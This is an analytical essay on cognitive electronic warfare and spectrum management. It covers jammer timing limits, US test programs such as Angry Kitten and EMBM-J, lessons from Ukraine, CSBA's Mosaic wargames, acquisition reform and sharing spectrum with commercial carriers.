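A jammer may have to react within microseconds. *Ultra-CAN* (2026) modeled a drone radio link that changes frequency 100,000 times a second, spending 10 microseconds on each. A jammer fixed on part of the band hit 25 percent of the bursts, and one that swept the band blindly hit 12.2 percent. A jammer that tried to detect and follow each burst hit none, because it took longer than 10 microseconds to react.

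Faster processing can only partly fix this. Radio waves travel 3 kilometers in 10 microseconds. If the path from transmitter to jammer to receiver is more than 3 kilometers longer than the direct path, the jamming arrives after the link has moved on, even if the jammer processes the signal instantly. This is another reason to put small jammers close to the enemy.

Learning takes longer because the jammer has to wait for the enemy's response. The simulated jammer in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) can use two waveforms at four power levels each, which gives it eight options. If it took two seconds to see whether an option had worked against a radar, trying each option ten times would take 160 seconds. A missile flying at 250 meters per second covers 40 kilometers in that time. A jammer that protects a ship must therefore do most of its learning before the attack.

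The clearest American test results come from a jamming pod called Angry Kitten, which the Air Force flew on 30 sorties over two weeks in April 2022. Engineers updated its mission data every night to deal with the threats it had met that day, according to Breaking Defense (2022). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test* reports that flights the next day confirmed the improvements. Keith Kirk, who managed the experiments, said this would have been very hard without software built to open standards. The test showed that a good engineering team can adapt a jammer overnight, though the pod did not learn by itself.

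Later tests shortened the delay. The Air Force finished testing the pod on the F-16 in early 2025 and moved on to larger aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130*. On the F-16, the pod used files prepared before the flight. TWZ's *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates* describes how engineers aboard the C-130 could change the jamming mid-mission using feedback from range control. The task would be much harder in combat, where engineers would have no range control to tell them how the threat radar responded.

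In 2021, Clark recommended that Congress support both cognitive systems that respond in real time and automated reprogramming for older systems that can't. Demarest (2023) reported in *Spectrum Warfare Wing’s Koslov eyes fast retooling for ‘wicked threats’* that the Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing was also seeking faster reprogramming. Some upgrades need more than new software, however, and Clark warned that adding a new sensor or countermeasure to a modern ship or aircraft can take years because its systems are so tightly integrated.

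### What operators hand over

Clark and colleagues write that operators will have to "yield some decision-making" to the system for networked jammers to work at machine speed. This is plainly right for reactions, since nobody can approve a response that is needed within microseconds. But a person can often review what a jammer has learned over several minutes, and engineers can check an overnight update before anyone flies with it. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let software choose among permitted responses, but a much weaker reason to let it decide which responses are permitted.

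The commander's list of tasks would need prohibitions as well as priorities, because the best signal for blinding an enemy radar might also cut off a friendly radio or disrupt an airliner's navigation. *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (2025) describes one safeguard, which is to jam with notches, or quiet gaps, at the frequencies that a protected link uses. The experiment used three software-defined radios to produce the jamming, radar and communication signals, and measured the effects on the radar and the link. A hardware combiner joined the three signals, so the test left out the reflections, movement and unexpected users of a real battlefield.

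American policy restricts autonomous electronic attack less than most other autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to approve many proposed autonomous weapons. The 2012 version waived that approval for systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. The January 2023 revision kept the exemption. An exempt jammer still has to comply with the laws of war and the commander's rules of engagement. The exemption makes less sense where people's lives depend on the jammed equipment, or where the same software also picks targets for missiles.

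### Adaptation in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown how fast electronic warfare can change in combat. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, the figure was 6 percent. Patt said a new weapon was most effective for only about two weeks.

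People have done much of this adaptation by changing equipment. Drone makers moved their control and video links to new frequencies, and jammer makers followed. An amplifier and antenna built for one band may be useless in another, however well the software learns. This supports Clark's request for both better algorithms and systems that cover several gigahertz of spectrum.

Drones guided through fiber-optic cable are a more serious problem for jammers. Russian forces began using them in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. These drones have no radio link for a jammer to attack or a cognitive system to study. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but defenders still have to find the drone by other means and stop it with nets, guns or other drones. Even cognitive jammers that defeat radio-controlled drones may leave troops exposed to an enemy that has switched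 to cable.

### Testing on unfamiliar signals

Engineers can test a library jammer with the signals in its library, but to test a cognitive jammer they need signals that its developers kept out of the training data. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) distinguishes two tasks. In specific emitter identification, the software treats every signal as coming from a known transmitter and picks which one. In unknown emitter detection, it must detect when a signal comes from none of them. High accuracy at identification is weak evidence of accuracy at detection, because software that must always pick a known transmitter will also pick one for a new radar.

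*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) shows one way to detect unknown types of drones from their radio signals. The software converts each signal into a point in an abstract space, where signals from the same type of drone form a cluster. It then measures how far a new signal is from the center of each cluster, allowing for the cluster's spread. For each type, it sets a limit equal to the average distance of that type's own signals from the center plus three standard deviations. If a new signal is beyond the limit for the nearest type, the software labels it unknown and stores it. It later groups the stored signals into possible new types.

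The method assumes that these distances roughly follow a normal distribution, so about 1 in 740 signals of a known type would fall outside the limit. A receiver that classified 1,000 pulses a second would raise more than one false alarm a second unless it combined evidence from many pulses. Detecting a new signal also does not reveal how to jam it.

*Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* tested whether a receiver could recognize unfamiliar jamming. Three simulated jammers learned their own strategies, and the proposed detector detected them with a probability of 0.86 to 0.92, an improvement over the benchmark's 0.68 to 0.76. However, all three strategies used the same eight combinations of waveform and power, and a new enemy jammer might use a waveform that wasn't among them.

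### Simulators and live ranges

Clark and colleagues propose doing most practical training in simulators instead of upgrading live ranges. Chinese and Russian satellites can intercept signals from American ranges, so US crews would be reluctant to practice their best techniques there. A range that copied an advanced Chinese radar would also show China how much American intelligence had learned about it. Units could also use simulators at their home bases, where many had only classroom or computer lessons between major exercises. Some live training would continue, partly with "closed-loop" equipment that sends a description of each signal over a secure link instead of transmitting the signal itself.

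The secrecy argument for simulators is strong, and learning systems strengthen the case because they may need thousands of trials. But a simulator models only the enemy systems its programmers anticipated. In *Ultra-CAN*, retraining a receiver on jammed signals restored the link against jamming confined to part of the band, but the training data covered the same types of jamming and the same range of power as the test. A force facing a new enemy system would not have that information. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey of how radars resist false targets, calls for more realistic jammer models in studies that treat the contest as a game.

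Most commercial firms cannot access test areas with the conditions their products might face in combat, as Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants to change that. *StormWave* (2026) offers a portable, open-source platform for testing radio links against interference over the air, but leaves learning-based interference for future work.

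Live ranges also mostly reproduce threats that intelligence agencies already know about, so upgrading them would not solve the problem of unfamiliar signals. It would be better to run most trials in simulation and then check a sample with real equipment, using signals hidden from the developers. Shielded indoor chambers could hide the most sensitive of these tests from satellites.

### Buying a system that fills no known gap

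In 2019 Clark and colleagues judged that the United States was among the leaders in cognitive electronic warfare technology but had trouble getting it into service. One obstacle was the Pentagon's requirements process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which is based on capability gaps. Cognitive systems are meant for signals that nobody has predicted, so planners could not identify the gap these systems would fill.

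Clark and Gunzinger found other obstacles in how the Pentagon organized its buying. Separate offices bought sensors, communication networks and weapons, and a manager who relied on another office's technology risked being held up by its delays. Officials often kept technical experts out of discussions about requirements, for fear of giving one company an advantage. As a result, the Navy might wastefully buy separate radios, radars and passive sensors, even though the new antenna array for its SLQ-32 jammer could also do those jobs.

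Clark and colleagues propose starting from opportunities instead. Developers would suggest ways to improve important missions, and each idea would have to pass a series of tests for military value, feasibility, compatibility with other systems and ease of maintenance. Program managers would be responsible for eliminating bad ideas early, rather than for delivering a product no matter what. DARPA and the services' rapid-development offices already do some of this.

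The proposal still requires guesses about the future, because someone has to choose the test signals and scenario for judging a jammer's value against unknown signals. Those choices bring back some of the assumptions that CSBA criticizes in JCIDS. Clark's 2021 testimony suggests addressing this in part by valuing adaptability above predicted performance against one threat in one scenario. Buyers could measure adaptability through tests with hidden signals.

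In August 2025 the Pentagon's leaders ordered an end to JCIDS. They told the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military board at the center of the process, to stop, as far as the law allowed, approving the services' individual requirements and instead rank the joint force's main operational problems. They also planned to set aside money for promising solutions. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced that portfolio acquisition executives, with authority over groups of related programs, would replace program executive officers.

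These changes remove some of the obstacles that CSBA described, and the reserve could help a good prototype enter service sooner. But officials would still start with a list of problems, and a cognitive jammer would have a clear claim to the money only if they included "signals we have not predicted" on that list.

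## Software that coordinates a force's use of the spectrum

Every new jammer also makes friendly radars and radios harder to operate. Clark and colleagues note that without coordination, a radar can illuminate friendly units, a jammer can interfere with friendly passive receivers, or an enemy can pick up a radio message. They expect China and Russia to do much of this coordination in advance, but a visiting force has to manage its frequencies as it operates, which is the purpose of electromagnetic battle management software.

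### Displays, decision aids and automatic control

The software needs data on where the emitters are, what friendly units plan to do, and which signals the enemy is using. It also needs rules, such as a list of distress and navigation frequencies that nobody may jam. From these it calculates which systems would interfere with each other and which transmissions the enemy could probably detect. It then gives each system a channel, a time, a direction and a power limit, or warns that no arrangement will meet every unit's needs.

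Battle management products differ in how much they leave to people. A display shows who is transmitting and where transmissions conflict. A decision aid compares possible plans and may recommend one, but a person chooses. An automatic controller sends new settings straight to the radios and jammers. A display that is a minute out of date can still be useful, but an automatic controller with the same delay might put a jammer on a channel that a friendly radio has just moved to.

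### Four systems on three channels

Suppose a small force has three channels for a jammer, a radar, a data link and a passive receiver. The jammer interferes with the other three systems, and the radar interferes with the receiver. The data link can share a channel with either the radar or the receiver.

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to assign the channels. The jammer can take any of the three, which leaves two for the radar. The receiver has to avoid both the jammer and the radar, so it gets the remaining channel. The data link only has to avoid the jammer, so it has two choices. So 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 12 assignments work.

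If the enemy blocks one channel, none of the remaining 16 assignments works, because the jammer, radar and receiver each need their own channel. The software then has to put two of them on the same channel and separate them some other way. The radar and receiver are a good pair, because if the radar's pulses fill a tenth of the time, the receiver can ignore its input during them and listen for the other nine tenths. The software could instead point the jammer's beam away from the receiver or turn down its power, but then the jammer would protect a smaller area. The mission determines which loss matters least, so the commander has to set priorities before the fight.

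With 50 emitters and 20 channels there are about 10⁶⁵ possible assignments, and a computer checking a billion a second would need around 10⁴⁸ years to try them all. The software need not try them all if no emitter conflicts with more than 19 others. It can then assign channels to the emitters one at a time, in 50 steps, and always find a free channel for the next. The hard cases come when emitters crowd together and each conflicts with more neighbors than there are channels. Movement makes the problem harder because the conflicts keep changing and the software's information about them is always slightly out of date.

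### Putting the software in every radio

Clark and colleagues want every radar, radio, jammer and decoy to be able to listen as well as transmit. A radio that detected jamming could then change frequency or wait, turn its beam away from likely enemy receivers, and use only as much power as the message requires. They expect this to add little cost because most modern antenna arrays can already transmit and receive. That is reasonable for the antenna, but detecting a faint signal next to one's own transmitter is harder than they suggest.

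The Center would also put management software aboard each system, so that it could adjust to nearby systems using the signals it detects and send fewer messages. Each system would have several functions. If the force lost its only dedicated jammer, for instance, a radar with the right software might take over some of the jamming.

CSBA proposes context-centric command, in which a commander controls whichever forces he or she can communicate with, subject to trades with other commanders. Military planners normally draw up a chain of command first and then try to build a communications network that supports it. If jamming split a force of twelve ships and drones into groups of seven and five, the senior commander would keep the seven and a junior officer would take charge of the five. Planning software would do much of the work of a staff.

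### When jamming splits the force

Clark and colleagues concede that an enemy can jam a network and listen to it. Shrinking the network to the units still in contact is a good way to deal with the loss of service. It does less to prevent detection, because those units still transmit and must keep exchanging signals to know who is in the group.

The reply also has a gap that matters especially for spectrum management, because interference crosses command boundaries. A powerful jammer can disrupt a friendly group far beyond the range of its own low-power data link, so two groups that have lost contact may choose settings that interfere with each other. Onboard listening helps only with systems that transmit. In the example above, the jammer's software could detect the radar and the data link but not the passive receiver, so it might move the jammer onto the receiver's channel with no sign of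 a problem. A force that follows CSBA's advice to sense passively will have more of these silent users.

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a later CSBA study, suggests that separated groups use their own sensors and AI models to predict what the others are doing between updates. This could work for a while if the groups started from the same plan. But the concept encourages junior commanders to improvise, which makes them harder for their own side to predict, as well as for the enemy. A simpler precaution would be to set aside some channels for listening before the fight begins and forbid any jammer that has lost contact from transmitting on them. That would waste some spectrum, and an enemy who noticed the quiet channels could hide signals there.

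### Standards, secrets and many controllers at once

Clark and colleagues thought the biggest obstacles were incompatible data standards and different levels of security classification. For the standards problem, they pointed to gateways, such as the Battlefield Airborne Communications Node, and to STITCHES, a DARPA technology that translates between different systems' formats. Translation can't supply information that the first system never recorded, such as the time it measured a bearing.

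Classification is a harder problem, because a receiver may depend on a secret technique that a jammer's crew isn't cleared to know about. The software could instruct the crew to avoid a channel without giving a reason, but a pattern of such instructions would itself reveal something. In 2019, tools that pass data automatically between security levels were less mature than the translators.

Working with allies makes both problems worse. The 2019 study describes American alliances as a major advantage, but reports that working with NATO forces was becoming more difficult as the United States introduced networked and cognitive systems that other members lacked. The Pentagon generally did not share electronic warfare technology with Japanese industry because it doubted Japan's industrial security. A plan to listen and jam from Japanese territory needs better arrangements for sharing that technology.

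The study also names algorithms for distributed control as an unsolved problem. A single controller has information about every conflict, but when each system runs its own copy of the program, each copy has information about only some of them and must make choices compatible with the others'. If two radios collide on one channel and both jump to the same empty one, they collide again. A random delay or a fixed order of priority can stop this from repeating. It is much harder to show that such rules will keep working for dozens of moving systems when an enemy is jamming some of the channels. By 2019 the US military had fielded a few small networks built for particular jobs, but had not developed large ones that could form as needed.

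### The Mosaic wargames

CSBA tested a broader form of machine-aided command in three wargames set around 2035. In the concept, called Mosaic Warfare, many small units with one or two functions each combine and recombine during an operation. People decide what to do, and software works out which units should do it. DARPA sponsored the work and was also promoting the concept.

Each game had two American teams with forces of roughly equal total capability. The Traditional team had a force based on the Pentagon's existing plans and planned its operations by hand. The Mosaic team had some large ships and aircraft, but also many small units, which CSBA hypothetically funded by moving about $100 billion out of other future procurement.

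A Mosaic commander typed in a task with its location, priority, timing and acceptable risk. Units then "bid" for the task according to how well they could do it, much as a ride-sharing service matches drivers to passengers. The control system offered three plans. The commander could pick one, or change the orders and run the system again, but could not write a plan directly. INFORMS (2019), an operations research society, described the system as a heuristic that imitated some features of AI but was "not a true AI".

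The Mosaic teams planned faster and more consistently than the Traditional teams, and carried out more actions at the same time. In the third game, the teams had to weaken a network of enemy sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. The Mosaic team achieved its aims after two of the three phases, while the Traditional team never did. The Mosaic force lost more units, but they were mostly small or unmanned and cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's losses.

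Clark, Patt and Schramm acknowledge that no live players took the enemy's part in these games. The enemy followed a script, which the organizers sometimes adjusted, so the games could not show whether the Mosaic force confused a human opponent. The games included enemy jamming of communications, but the organizers assumed that the units' systems were compatible and that a working control system was possible, so the players never faced the standards problem.

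The finding that commanders trusted the software is also weaker than it sounds. Players quickly accepted most of its proposals, including unusual ones, but they had no option to substitute their own plan, and the simplified controller could not explain in detail how a proposal would work. Teams also focused on the single score the system gave each plan. These results are some evidence that officers will use such a tool, but they also suggest that officers may accept its proposals without checking them.

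The way CSBA calculated one of the measures, complexity, favored the Mosaic force. CSBA counted the possible combinations of sensors, command posts and weapons. A force with two of each has 8 combinations, and one with six of each has 216. Splitting the same capability into smaller pieces therefore raises the score, whether or not it confuses the enemy.

The speed result is more interesting, but its cause is unclear. The Mosaic team had more people, as well as different forces and better software. Its lead in the number of actions narrowed in the third game, when returning players on the Traditional team left more tactics to subordinates. Some of that lead may therefore have come from delegation, which needs no new software. A fourth game that gave the planning tool to a team with traditional forces would have helped separate these effects.

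### What the Pentagon has built since 2020

In September 2020, the Defense Department issued a spectrum strategy that consolidated its strategies from 2013 and 2017. The Pentagon defines spectrum superiority as controlling the spectrum at a given time and place while affecting the enemy's ability to do the same. This is close to CSBA's definition, but the similarity is not evidence that CSBA influenced the strategy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analyzed 32 studies of the Pentagon's problems in this field and found recurring complaints about organization, technology, concepts and training.

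GAO's main concern was who would carry out the strategy. Its *Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) found that the Pentagon had not fully implemented either earlier strategy because it had not given senior leaders the necessary authority and resources or set up a way to check progress. The new strategy risked the same outcome. GAO made five recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed fully with two and partly with three. By March 2021 senior leaders were reviewing an implementation plan, according to GAO's *Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2021), and the defense secretary signed it that July.

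CSBA had put more weight on the lack of a good concept for fighting in the spectrum. GAO's explanation is at least as important, because a better concept would also have stalled with nobody in charge of it.

The main joint program is Electromagnetic Battle Management – Joint (EMBM-J), which belongs to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA released a first version in December 2023 to improve awareness of the spectrum (SatNews, *DISA releases electromagnetic spectrum capability to enhance modern warfighting*, 2023). This version was a display with a common data layer meant to connect it to the services' own tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *DISA Unveils 1st Iteration of Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Capability*. DISA then awarded the software company Palantir $9.8 million to develop the next version (DISA, 2024).

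A decision aid followed on April 21, 2025. According to DISA (2025), it helps staffs analyze a mission, develop and compare plans for using the spectrum, and test them in a virtual wargame. It serves the large headquarters that plan future operations. The aid is useful, but it is very different from CSBA's proposal, in which software aboard a jammer would change its settings during the fight.

The services have continued with their own tools. In 2019 Clark and colleagues suggested that the Army's Electronic Warfare Planning and Management Tool and the Navy's Real-Time Spectrum Operations system might be starting points for a joint network. In November 2025 the Army still listed a version of its tool, now called EWPMT-X, among its electronic warfare office's notable programs. The Air Force has a separate battle management program, which HigherGov's *Electromagnetic Battle Management* describes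 as being in development and demonstration. Separate programs can suit each service's needs, but they leave in place the standards problem that a joint system has to solve.

Industry has gone further toward automatic control. In March 2026, L3Harris announced that it had connected its battle management software to Hivemind, Shield AI's program for directing unmanned vehicles, according to I-Connect007. The combination could let a drone move or change its jamming in response to the signals around it. The companies called the demonstration a success, but connecting two programs is little evidence of how they would perform against an enemy. The same month, CACI said that Spectral, a shipboard signals intelligence system it is building for the Navy, had passed Milestone C, the Pentagon's decision point for starting production. Spectral is not a battle manager, but it would improve ships' ability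 to listen for signals, which any battle manager needs.

### Sharing the spectrum with phone companies

In peacetime the military also has to coordinate with civilian users, above all mobile phone companies. Both want frequencies between about 2 and 8 gigahertz, which combine good range with a high data rate. Clark (2025) told the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2025 that the armed forces would need more access to the spectrum. Crews need to test and train on enemy frequencies as well as the usual American ones, because US jammers and decoys have to work on both. The Golden Dome missile shield would also need radars operating continuously across the country, where the military had mostly used the spectrum occasionally.

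The wireless industry argues that the United States is falling behind China, which reportedly plans to offer its phone companies up to 1,500 megahertz more of these frequencies by the mid-2030s. The industry also wants American bands to match those abroad, which would let manufacturers sell the same equipment in many countries. Clark calls the Chinese lead an illusion, because the PLA can push commercial users off a frequency whenever it needs to and keeps reserve units at regional radio offices to do this. He adds that the allies whose bands the industry wants to match have far fewer military systems to accommodate. The United States has over 100 high-power jamming aircraft, more than its European and Indo-Pacific allies combined.

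Clark is right that a Chinese license is less secure than it looks. But a company that loses its frequencies during an exercise still has them on most other days, when it can build networks and sell equipment. The commercial advantage could be real even if the PLA gives up nothing.

Military and commercial users could share some bands. Between 3,450 and 3,550 megahertz, fixed rules separate them by time and place. In the neighboring band, up to 3,700 megahertz, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) separates them automatically. When the system detects a government user, software moves lower-priority users to other frequencies. CBRS controls spectrum this way every day, though under much easier conditions than a war, since its users cooperate and follow an agreed order of priority. A 2023 Pentagon study found that even this system would need changes to cope with fast-moving airborne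 radars.

Clark acknowledges that sharing costs money. Companies need spare frequencies and extra equipment, so they bid less for licenses. Federal auctions between 2020 and early 2022 give a rough idea of how much less. Carriers do not share the band just above CBRS with military radars, and its licenses raised about $290 million per megahertz. The band with fixed sharing rules raised about $225 million per megahertz, and CBRS about $65 million. CBRS licenses also have lower power limits and cover smaller areas, so sharing explains only part of the difference.

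In July 2025 Congress ordered the government to find at least 800 megahertz of spectrum for new auctions, but exempted the frequencies from 3.1 to 3.45 gigahertz, which important military radars use, and from 7.4 to 8.4 gigahertz.
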